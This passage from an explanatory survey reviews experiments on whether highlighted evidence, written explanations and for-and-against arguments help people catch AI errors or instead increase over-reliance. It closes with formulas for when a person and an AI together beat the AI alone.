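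González and colleagues also removed questions where the system had found the right answer in an irrelevant passage. Asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, it correctly named Oscar Nuñez, but the evidence described him only as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. In everyday use, people would encounter such cases and might reject the right answer. The researchers also removed some easy errors, such as answering a question about a date with a place, so the remaining errors were harder to catch. It is unclear which filter mattered more.

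This study tested passages with no words highlighted inside them. Of the on-screen paragraph readers whose feedback González and colleagues analysed, 40% asked for key facts to be highlighted. The researchers expect this would help, but it could also lead people to skip the rest of the passage.

### Plausible answers and shared wording

About 30% of the questions led many participants to accept the same wrong answer. González and colleagues examined these questions and found two main patterns.

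In 60% to 65% of these cases, the evidence made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. One question asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents. The system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence, and the evidence described him as a Portuguese Catholic priest and Franciscan friar, with no mention of adoption. The right answer was Saint William of Perth, but someone who knows little about saints would see a real saint, a real article, and nothing to contradict the answer. The confidence score was more useful here, because with 15 cents to win or lose, accepting an answer that has a 37% chance of being right loses about 4 cents on average.

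Another 30% to 35% of the cases involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. According to the evidence sentence, 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted 30, apparently because the start of the sentence repeated words from the question.

Fok and Weld's argument explains the first mistake, since even a careful reader couldn't have confirmed the answer from that passage. It doesn't explain the second, because the sentence contained everything needed to reject "30". People can still just match words when the evidence on the screen is conclusive.

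People may also judge evidence by whether its conclusion sounds true, which psychologists call belief bias. The argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, yet people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested whether highlights can overcome this bias in reading comprehension.

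In their first experiment, 123 crowdworkers read a question and a Wikipedia passage and guessed a model's answer, whether or not it was true. One model answered normally. The researchers had trained the other to follow an absurd rule and answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Some people saw highlights on the ten words with the highest attribution scores. The scores came from either ordinary gradients or integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the real text.

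Without highlights, people guessed the absurd model's answer 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. They saw the model's answer after every question but still didn't work out the rule. With highlights, they guessed its answer 58% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with ordinary gradients. For the normal model, highlights raised correct guesses from 45% to 84% with integrated gradients and 79% with ordinary gradients.

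So highlights can help people predict a model's answer even when that answer seems strange to them. Predicting an answer is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong, and participants in this experiment did not have to accept or reject any answers.

In the second experiment, 48 people saw the highlights of two models side by side and chose the model they expected to perform better. They chose the normal model over the absurd one 89% of the time with ordinary gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. The researchers then replaced the absurd model with a smaller one that scored about 20 points below the normal model but whose mistakes were more ordinary. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with ordinary gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. Highlights that expose an absurd model may therefore be little use against one whose errors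 look reasonable, as the Saint Anthony error did.

### The cost of checking

The baseball question suggests that people do not always use the evidence they have. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose to rely on the AI when the effort of checking outweighs what they stand to gain.

A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one line. Suppose the AI is right with probability c, a right decision is worth B, and checking always finds the right answer at a cost in effort of k. Checking then pays if

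(1 − c) · B > k

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making k smaller, but only if k was large to begin with and following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

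The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than the bare suggestion, presumably because following the list was about as tiring as solving the maze. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people tried it, and each saw about three wrong suggestions.

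People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the formula above, with c at 80%, the higher payment raises the gain from checking from 0.2 cents to 10 cents per maze.

These results qualify Fok and Weld's argument. A highlighted path or a list of directions lets anyone fully verify the suggested exit in a maze of any size, but only highlighted paths in hard mazes reduced over-reliance, so being able to verify an answer was not enough. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree and cite the maze experiments as support for the idea that explanations can help by reducing the effort verification takes.

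The explanation based on checking effort is also consistent with the review and question-answering experiments. Beer and book reviews are quick to read, and checking the highlights properly meant reading the whole review, so highlights could save little effort. Finding a patron saint in Wikipedia takes much longer than reading a highlighted sentence, so highlights could save more effort there. However, mazes are easier to check than most texts, because a line through a wall is plainly an error, while a sentence about a saint can be true and look relevant without helping to answer the question.

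### Statements about contracts

Contracts should suit highlights because they are long and tedious to read, and a single clause can often settle a question about them. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested this with people who had degrees in administration or law and worked in legal functions. Each person judged up to six statements about non-disclosure agreements, with seven minutes per statement to decide whether the contract supported it, contradicted it or did not mention the matter.

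Participants had to wait before they could reveal the model's label and confidence score. In the version with highlights, they made a first decision, then saw the contract's most influential words highlighted and decided again. About 35 to 40 people took part in each version.

| What people got | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | 76.0% | 28.1% |
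| The same plus an "I don't know" option and a fictional job role | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same plus feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same plus highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the highlights. People with highlights did slightly better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which resembles the pattern on beer reviews. But the model was right on roughly nine statements in ten, so there were few errors to catch. The percentages for wrong labels are consistent with 7 right decisions out of 26 without highlights and 4 out of 27 with them, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also compared people's decisions before and after seeing the highlights and found no consistent benefit.

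In every version, people's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was at least 9.6 points below that of the model working alone. Both accounts need to explain why highlights helped so little in a task that seems well suited to them.

One likely reason is that the software highlighted single words, up to a fifth of the contract, and scattered words are harder to check than a clause. Another is that some statements had no matching clause. If the contract never mentions the return of documents, no highlight can prove that, and the reader has to search the whole contract. Fok and Weld point out the same limit in mazes, where a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is no way out.

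The third reason is that the clause can be on the screen and still be hard to interpret. In a follow-up, 23 people judged two statements each, with highlights and a warning that the model had probably got them wrong. The highlights led people to the right part of a contract that the model had misread.

In the follow-up, one of the researchers also reread 29 of the statements and decided that the official label was wrong for 11 of them. With the corrected labels, participants' F1 score on these statements rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured participants somewhat, because the researcher changed a label only when agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Even so, some of the apparent model errors that people failed to catch were probably correct answers.

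Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest comparing such highlights with simpler ones that ignore the model and mark the words a statement shares with the contract.

### Matching a summary with its article

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, had already tried something similar on news stories. Their 271 participants had three minutes to read a short summary and choose which of three articles it came from. A model scored each article for its similarity to the summary. Four of the 16 questions were easy. In the other 12, the articles covered the same subject and differed only in details, and the model gave the correct article the highest score only a third of the time.

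One group saw only the model's similarity scores. A second group also saw highlights from SHAP, a widely used method that here scored each word by how much it raised or lowered the similarity score. A third saw three key sentences per article that summarising software had chosen. The last two groups saw highlights the researchers had designed for the task.

The task-specific highlights worked as follows:

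1. For each sentence of the summary, the software found the three most similar sentences in every article.
2. It coloured them to match, so that pink sentences in the article corresponded to the pink sentence in the summary.
3. It marked phrases that were identical in both with the darkest shade.

One version measured similarity by shared wording. The other used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which can be high even when two sentences use different words for the same thing.

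| Help on the hard questions | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Key sentences | 36.7% |
| Highlights matched by meaning | 58.6% |

All differences from the first row were statistically significant, and highlights matched by wording were also a significant improvement. People with highlights matched by meaning took 32.9 seconds per hard question, compared with 41.7 for those with only scores. The SHAP group was also faster than the scores-only group but did barely better than random guessing.

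One summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile that had made rivers rise and forced people to leave their homes. Only the rising rivers distinguished the right article from the other two. The task-specific highlights marked that detail, but SHAP did not clearly mark it, because SHAP shows what mattered to the model and the model's scores were nearly the same for all three articles.

This is the best result for highlighted text in the tasks discussed here, and it supports the verifiability argument. The reader could compare the details in each coloured sentence with the summary. These highlights mark information that a person needs for the decision. Chen and Talwalkar, two of the researchers, stress in a later article that the highlights don't explain the model at all.

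Shared wording misled people about the baseball leagues but helped them here. I suspect this is because readers could compare all three articles, whereas González and colleagues' participants saw evidence for only one answer.

Fok and Weld make a similar prediction about mazes. When people must decide which of three exits is nearest, highlighting a path to one exit should help little, but showing the shortest paths to all three should help a lot.

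However, the task was close to ideal for this kind of highlight. Kim and colleagues had edited each summary to include a detail found only in the right article, and matching sentences is a good way to find it. Participants were also poor judges of whether the highlights helped them. Most people in every group with highlights found them helpful, including those whom SHAP had made less accurate.

### Highlighted facts in a worked answer

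Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and the reader has to find any faulty step. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed models to repeat the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts in matching colours wherever the reasoning used them. This made the models slightly more accurate on most of the tests, so a user would have fewer errors to catch.

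To test whether the highlights also help people, the researchers took 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. They made a second copy of each answer with the same words but no highlights. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each, with or without highlights, and had two minutes per answer.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
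| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |

The text was otherwise identical, so this test isolates the effect of highlighting unusually well. Results varied a lot between students. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce the rise in accepted right answers, but not the rise in accepted wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, since models are usually right much more than half the time. With a as the share of right answers, the figures in the table imply an improvement if

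5.7a > 17.4(1 − a)

which means that a must be above roughly 75%. But once a passes about 78%, a student would do better by accepting every answer without reading it. Highlights are therefore the best choice only in a very narrow range, at least for someone who wants the most right decisions and doesn't mind which errors slip through.

The result doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the cost-of-checking account. Highlights cut the time by a quarter, so checking seemed to become easier, yet over-reliance rose. The students may have saved time by checking less. In an invented problem, a shop has 48 eggs and sells three boxes of 12. A model might highlight "48", "three" and "12" correctly and then calculate 48 − 12 = 36. The colours make it easy to confirm that the numbers came from the question, but the error is in how the model combined them, which takes as much work to check as before.

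The verifiability argument accounts for this better. The highlights let students check where a fact came from, but the task was to judge whether the answer was right.

### Full articles, passages and written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from a document. Their 162 participants, in three groups of 54, judged answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers included where a study took place, which threats the animal faced and what the researchers recommended. Irons and colleagues made about 30% of the answers wrong by asking a language model for plausible but incorrect versions.

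One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method found best matched the words of the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
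| Right decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per right decision | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The acceptance rates in the first two rows are approximate. They are calculated from the accuracy and overall acceptance that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but people with written explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either other group.

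The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without making people accept more errors, as we would expect if people check answers when checking takes little effort. The written explanations saved even more time but made people accept more errors. An explanation supporting an answer is another claim to check, and the people who received them had nothing to check them against.

The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of written explanations, though. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes identified wrong answers as wrong anyway. A model asked to judge whether the answer was correct would probably have misled fewer people.

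The results also depended on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given written explanations. They also seemed to do better than people given three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

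This fits the verifiability argument, because three paragraphs can easily contain a study's location but may not cover every threat to an animal that the article mentions. For lists and summaries, people who saw only the paragraphs accepted fewer answers than people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the first group may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it.

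## Highlights redesigned to prompt doubt

One-sided highlights support the AI's label whether it is right or wrong. One remedy is to also mark the words that count against the label, so that a reader who only skims the coloured words still sees the evidence against it. Researchers have tried this and several related designs, first with highlights and later with arguments written by language models.

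### Words for both labels

Two-sided highlights use the same attribution scores as one-sided ones. The software marks the highest-scoring words in the colour of the predicted label and the lowest-scoring words in the colour of the competing label. In the invented beer review, "lovely", "caramel", "high" and "hopes" keep the colour for "positive", while "flat", "thin" and "sour" get the colour for "negative".

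The scores of these seven words add up to 0.43, so the model would label a text made up of only these words positive with 61% confidence. That is close to the 64% for the full review, whereas the four positive words alone gave 94%. Someone who reads only the coloured words now gets a fair impression of how mixed the review is.

Researchers call an explanation contrastive if it answers the question "why this label rather than that one?" For a single word, the contrastive score is a difference:

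score for A rather than B = score for A − score for B

With three or more labels, this can change which words the software marks. Suppose a classifier sorts books into crime, thrillers and cookery. "Murder" might score 0.8 for crime and 0.7 for thrillers, and "detective" 0.6 and 0.1. "Murder" is the stronger evidence for crime, but "detective" separates crime from thrillers better, because its scores differ by 0.5 rather than 0.1. "Detective" is therefore the word to mark if the reader wants to know why the classifier didn't label the book a thriller.

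With two labels, the subtraction doubles every score and leaves the words in the same order. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If "lovely" scores +1.10 for "positive", it scores −1.10 for "negative", and the difference is 2.20. In a sentiment task, two-sided highlights therefore use scores the software already had, and the only change is that the reader sees the opposing words.

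In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, two-sided highlights increased over-reliance less than one-sided ones did. In the main experiment, about 100 people per task saw two-sided highlights throughout. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the one-sided group on beer reviews (p = 0.40) or book reviews (p = 0.42).

One likely reason is that most reviews, including those the AI labels correctly, contain something that counts against their label. A satisfied drinker may mention that the beer was a little thin. Two-sided highlights draw attention to that complaint as well as to the praise. Since the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, most of the doubt the highlights raised was unnecessary.

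### Two colours only when the AI is unsure

Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive highlights to raise doubt only where it is likely to be justified. They had in mind an efficient assistant, who admits doubts and argues for the alternative only when unsure. The procedure is short:

1. The classifier labels the review and calculates its confidence score.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the software marks only the words for the predicted label.
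3. If the score is below the threshold, it marks words for both labels in two colours.

The threshold was the median score, 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews, so each person saw 25 reviews in each form. That threshold is rather high, since a label with 85% confidence counts as doubtful. The researchers left finding a better one to later work.

One group saw words chosen by LIME. For another group, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase for each label to test whether better highlights would help more.

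As intended, people with adaptive highlights agreed with the AI less often on reviews below the threshold than people with one-sided highlights did. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label and confidence score on either beer reviews (p = 0.31) or book reviews (p = 0.28). The researcher's phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions than LIME's words. On the LSAT questions, the adaptive version added an argument for the AI's second choice when confidence was low, and accuracy again barely changed (p = 0.87).

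### More doubt without more accuracy

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The first is that people also had to catch the AI's high-confidence errors, for which adaptive highlights show only words supporting the AI's answer. This can't explain much of the result on the reviews, because seven of the AI's eight errors fell below the confidence threshold, leaving only one confident error in 50 reviews. Even if nobody caught that error without help and everybody caught it with better highlights, accuracy would rise by only two percentage points.

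The second reason is that people who doubted a label still had to make the right decision about it. This is more convincing. Of the 25 labels below the threshold, 18 were right and 7 were wrong, so accuracy improves only if

7w > 18r

where w is the increase in the share of wrong labels that people reject, and r is the increase for right labels. In other words, w has to be at least 2.6 times as large as r. If adaptive highlights make people reject 10 points more of the right labels, people must also reject about 26 points more of the wrong ones just to break even. A display that makes people equally suspicious of all 25 labels will make them less accurate.

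Another reason is probably that the display gave people no new information. It switched from one colour to two when the confidence score fell below a fixed threshold of about 89%, and every group with AI help could already see that score. The opposing words were already in the review, where anyone who read to the end would have seen them. To add information, the display would have to respond to something other than the score, as Feng and Boyd-Graber's selector responded to each quiz player's past results.

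### Highlights screened by people

Some highlighted words deserve no attention at all. If a classifier labels a film review negative partly because of the words "this" and "to", marking them in red only confuses the reader. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, used people's own judgement to filter such words out:

1. People look at ten film reviews and indicate which words matter for judging whether the review is positive or negative.
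2. A small model learns from these answers to predict whether people would consider any given word relevant.
3. For a new review, LIME finds the ten words that influenced the AI most. The software colours them blue for "positive" or red for "negative", with darker shades for higher scores.
4. The software turns a word grey if the small model predicts that people would consider it irrelevant.

The highlights are two-sided even before the filter. Grey words stay visible, so readers can still see that the AI used them.

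Lai and colleagues trained their classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make a reasonable number of mistakes. Participants each judged 20 reviews, and the classifier was wrong on half of them.

The first study divided 118 people into three groups. One group saw the unfiltered highlights. People in the other two groups each trained their own filter, either by writing down relevant words or by agreeing or disagreeing with the words the AI had highlighted. The filters had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, though people who wrote down their own words tended to do slightly worse. They named only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones, compared with about 52 for people who responded to the AI's highlights. Their filters had so few words to learn from that they often greyed out useful ones such as "best" and "like".

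For the second study, with 161 new participants, Lai and colleagues trained a single filter on the combined judgements of everyone who had criticised the AI's highlights. Two of the four groups saw randomly chosen reviews. On these reviews, the filter significantly reduced over-reliance, from 44.4% to 31.5%, and significantly raised accuracy, from 74.6% to 81.8%. The figures imply that acceptance of correct labels rose slightly, from about 94% to 95%. This is the best result for any of the redesigned highlights, because people caught more errors without rejecting more correct labels.

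The filter did not help the other two groups, who judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky choice of reviews, because mistakes in the first study were concentrated on two of the 20. This explanation is plausible, since the fixed set contained only ten wrong labels, whereas the random samples came from a collection with about 74. The random samples are therefore a better guide to the average review, but the fixed set shows that the benefit can disappear on particular reviews.

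A more serious limitation is that every group saw highlights, so there was no comparison with a label and confidence score alone. The filter may only have undone harm caused by poor highlights. On reviews that the AI had labelled wrongly, it raised the share of highlighted words supporting the true label from 35.9% to 43.5%, so most of the words still highlighted supported the wrong label. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw highlights for a much better classifier, which may have left less for a filter to remove.

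This kind of filter also can't help with every error. In the invented beer review, most people would rightly say that "lovely" and "caramel" are good evidence for a positive label. The label is wrong because other words outweigh them, and screening for relevance wouldn't reveal that.

### Arguments for and against from language models

A language model can argue for both sides in full sentences. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this idea in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, giving each person 20 claims, half of them false. Players of a game had written the claims to fool other people, so these claims were harder to judge than most.

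One group saw a single ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict. For a second group, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain separately why the claim was true and why it was false, then showed both explanations side by side without a verdict. A third group read ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and a fourth got both the passages and the single explanation. The table shows how often people judged the claim correctly.

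| What people saw with the claim | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

The single explanation had the same effect as one-sided highlights on beer reviews, but stronger. Replacing it with two arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. Both changes were significant.

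If a is the share of verdicts that are right, two arguments are better overall only when

21(1 − a) > 14a

which means when the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims. At that rate, the table implies an overall accuracy of about 69% with two arguments, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one explanation. Someone who copied every verdict would have beaten both groups.

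Even the improvement on wrong verdicts was limited. With two arguments, people judged 56% of these true-or-false claims correctly, which is not much better than guessing, so the arguments mostly undid the harm of the misleading explanation. People who read the Wikipedia passages did about as well on these claims and somewhat better on the others, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read the single explanation.

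People mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger. This worked when ChatGPT argued badly for the wrong side. For example, it argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14. In about 27% of their comments on how they had decided, participants noted that both arguments supported the same answer. But when a false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for all-time wins, the supporting argument repeated that he was third and the opposing one said he was fifth. A reader with no other source can't tell which is true. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about Neptune, which could make the wrong side harder to recognise.

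Sekwenz and colleagues' arguments for and against several laws had brought a similar trade-off when people reported illegal posts.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided arguments on problems that people could hardly check for themselves. High school graduates saw answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and judged whether each was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

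| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce the 7-point difference between the two-sided and answer-only groups, and perhaps also the 11-point difference between the two-sided and one-sided groups.

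People who read the model's full reasoning distinguished right from wrong answers as well as people who read both arguments did. In both groups, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points. People who read both arguments accepted fewer answers of either kind, which is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

A language model can also show its second choice only when its confidence is low, much as adaptive highlights do. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions ranging from science to spotting deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each.

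People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the model's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not significant. So people mainly adopted correct suggestions, and there is little sign that the second answer helped them overrule the model. However, no group saw the first answer alone, so the study can't establish whether the second answer helped.

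### Evidence without a verdict

Si and colleagues' results suggest that people may do better with source material than with a second argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on the cases where an AI's confidence was lowest. Participants checked individual sentences from Google Gemini's answers. A separate AI had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. The researchers tried ten ways of showing participants some or all of this material.

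People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence score. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. Si and colleagues did not get this result with two-sided arguments, as their participants became less accurate where the single explanation had been right.

As people became better at the task, even the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that pushed people towards a verdict made their decisions worse. Most experiments with highlights consist of a single short session, so they could not have detected such a change.

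Readers may also look for evidence only when they need it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants could easily open the evidence behind an AI's verdict. They relied on the evidence in every condition, but used it less when they also had a written explanation, turning to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is encouraging, although a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict gives readers no sign that they should check the evidence.

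### Usefulness and accuracy

People often like displays that don't improve their decisions. After the main task, Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's help had been useful. The table compares people who saw only the label and confidence score with people who also saw adaptive explanations prepared by a researcher. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and written arguments for the LSAT questions.

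| Share who found the AI's help useful | Label and confidence score | Adaptive explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| LSAT questions | 45% | 63% |

None of these differences came with a significant improvement in accuracy. Participants seemed to notice the quality of the highlights, though. On beer reviews, 53% found the researcher's adaptive highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Two-sided highlights got particularly low ratings. Bansal and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and did not test the ratings for significance.

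In Lai and colleagues' two studies, people's ratings of the AI's usefulness also did not match its effect on their decisions. In the first, people who had trained their own filter found the AI more useful but made no better decisions. In the second, the filter clearly improved decisions on the random reviews, but the people who saw it did not rate the AI as more useful. Participants seem to have cared more about having a say in the highlights than about how much the highlights helped them. Training the filter also made the task more mentally demanding.

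In Palod and colleagues' study, participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the two-sided one in 72%, although they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided argument. They rated the model's full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they did not, they were right 67% of the time. An explanation that seems to make sense can evidently make people less critical of the answer.

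Ratings and accuracy can also agree. When Cohen and colleagues gave students law school questions, those who read ChatGPT-5's own explanations were the most accurate and gave the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. Still, a good rating is poor evidence that people made good decisions.

Poor ratings should be interpreted with the same caution. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why an AI had classified a product review as fake or genuine: highlighted words in the review and a list of reasons written by a language model. Participants preferred the written reasons, with average ratings of 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.20 for help with the decision, on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). In their comments, the vast majority criticized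 the highlights, and some saw no reason for the choice of words. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read.

Naveed and colleagues point out that fake reviews are a hard case for highlights because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. In one fake review, the writer described buying the product for a daughter at Christmas and then for a son's birthday. The written explanation described this as a contradiction, which highlights on single words can't express. The researchers expect highlights to work better for sentiment classification, where individual words carry more of the meaning.

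The participants never had to decide whether a label was right, so the study doesn't show which explanation would have helped them catch errors. The researchers also instructed the language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and people may have preferred the written reasons partly because they were persuasive. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that participants were rating their overall impression. Several participants asked for short written reasons combined with a few selected highlights, but the study didn't test that combination.

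## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

Whether a display improves final decisions depends on how people react to it and how often the AI is right. A short formula separates the two influences.

### Team accuracy for two labels

With two labels, a final decision is right in two cases. Either the AI's label is right and the person accepts it, or the label is wrong and the person rejects it, which leaves only the correct one. Team accuracy T is therefore

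T = a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

where a is the AI's accuracy, p is the acceptance rate for right labels, and q is the acceptance rate for wrong labels.

In the review experiments of Bansal and colleagues, each participant saw 42 correct labels and 8 wrong ones. Someone who accepts 95% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones makes 39.9 + 4.8 = 44.7 correct decisions. That is 89%, about what people achieved on beer reviews with the label and confidence score. If highlights raised acceptance of correct labels by 2 points and acceptance of wrong labels by 10 points, the person would gain 42 × 0.02 = 0.84 correct decisions and lose 8 × 0.10 = 0.80. Team accuracy would barely change, although the person would miss 4 errors instead of 3.2.

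Someone who accepts every label has p = q = 1, so T equals a. The team's lead over the AI alone is

T − a = (1 − a)·(1 − q) − a·(1 − p)

The first term counts the errors the person catches, and the second counts the right labels they reject. The team beats the AI only if the first is larger, which means

(1 − q) / (1 − p) > a / (1 − a)

When the AI is 84% accurate, people must reject wrong labels at more than 5.25 times the rate at which they reject right ones to beat it. The person in the example rejects 60% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 12, and so beats the AI comfortably.

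### A more accurate AI

The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves.

| AI accuracy | Largest possible gain | Ratio of rejection rates to exceed | Right labels a person can reject before the gain is gone, if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 1 | 50% |
| 84% | 16 points | 5.25 | 9.5% |
| 96% | 4 points | 24 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 2 points | 49 | 1.0% |

With 98% accuracy, one label in 50 is wrong. A person who catches it but also rejects one right label has gained nothing.

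Language models now reach this level on simple reviews. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B was 97.8% accurate on Amazon reviews with two labels, and 98.0% when the prompt included five examples. A model about fifteen times as large did no better, so the remaining errors may be mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled reviews. On film reviews, the twelve models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) scored between 91.8% and 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) reports almost the same figure for it, 96.1%. Newer models would probably do at least as well.

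These figures don't apply to every text. The Amazon reviews have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. On a less familiar sentiment task, the language models no longer outperformed a simple word-counting method. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a test with three labels for Nepali sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with an F1 of about 0.90 out of 1, but it was not significantly better than a much smaller model trained for the task.

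Whether a person and an AI together beat the AI alone depends on how accurate the AI is. With the filtered highlights of Lai and colleagues, the most successful of the redesigns, people judging randomly chosen reviews accepted about 95% of the AI's right labels and 31.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a team with an AI that is 84% accurate would be right 91% of the time, 7 points better than the AI alone. With an AI that is 98% accurate, the team would be right 94.5% of the time, 3.5 points worse than the AI alone. People would probably accept more labels from a better AI, but then they would probably miss more of its errors too.

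Checking only the least certain labels makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 reviews and gets 20 wrong, and 12 of those errors are among the 100 labels with the lowest confidence scores. The AI is 88% accurate on those 100, so the ratio to exceed drops from 49 to about 7, but nobody checks the labels containing the other eight errors.

### More than two labels

When there are more than two labels, someone who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one. If r is the share of rejected wrong labels that the person replaces correctly, the formula becomes

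T = a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q)·r

The AI answered 13 of the 20 LSAT questions correctly, and each question had four options. Suppose a person rejects four of the AI's seven wrong answers and finds the right option for half of those. That adds two correct answers, so rejecting two right answers would cancel the gain. With only two labels, the same four rejections would add four correct answers, because rejecting a wrong label leaves only the right one. A display that only raises doubt is therefore less useful when there are more labels, unless it also helps people find the correct alternative.

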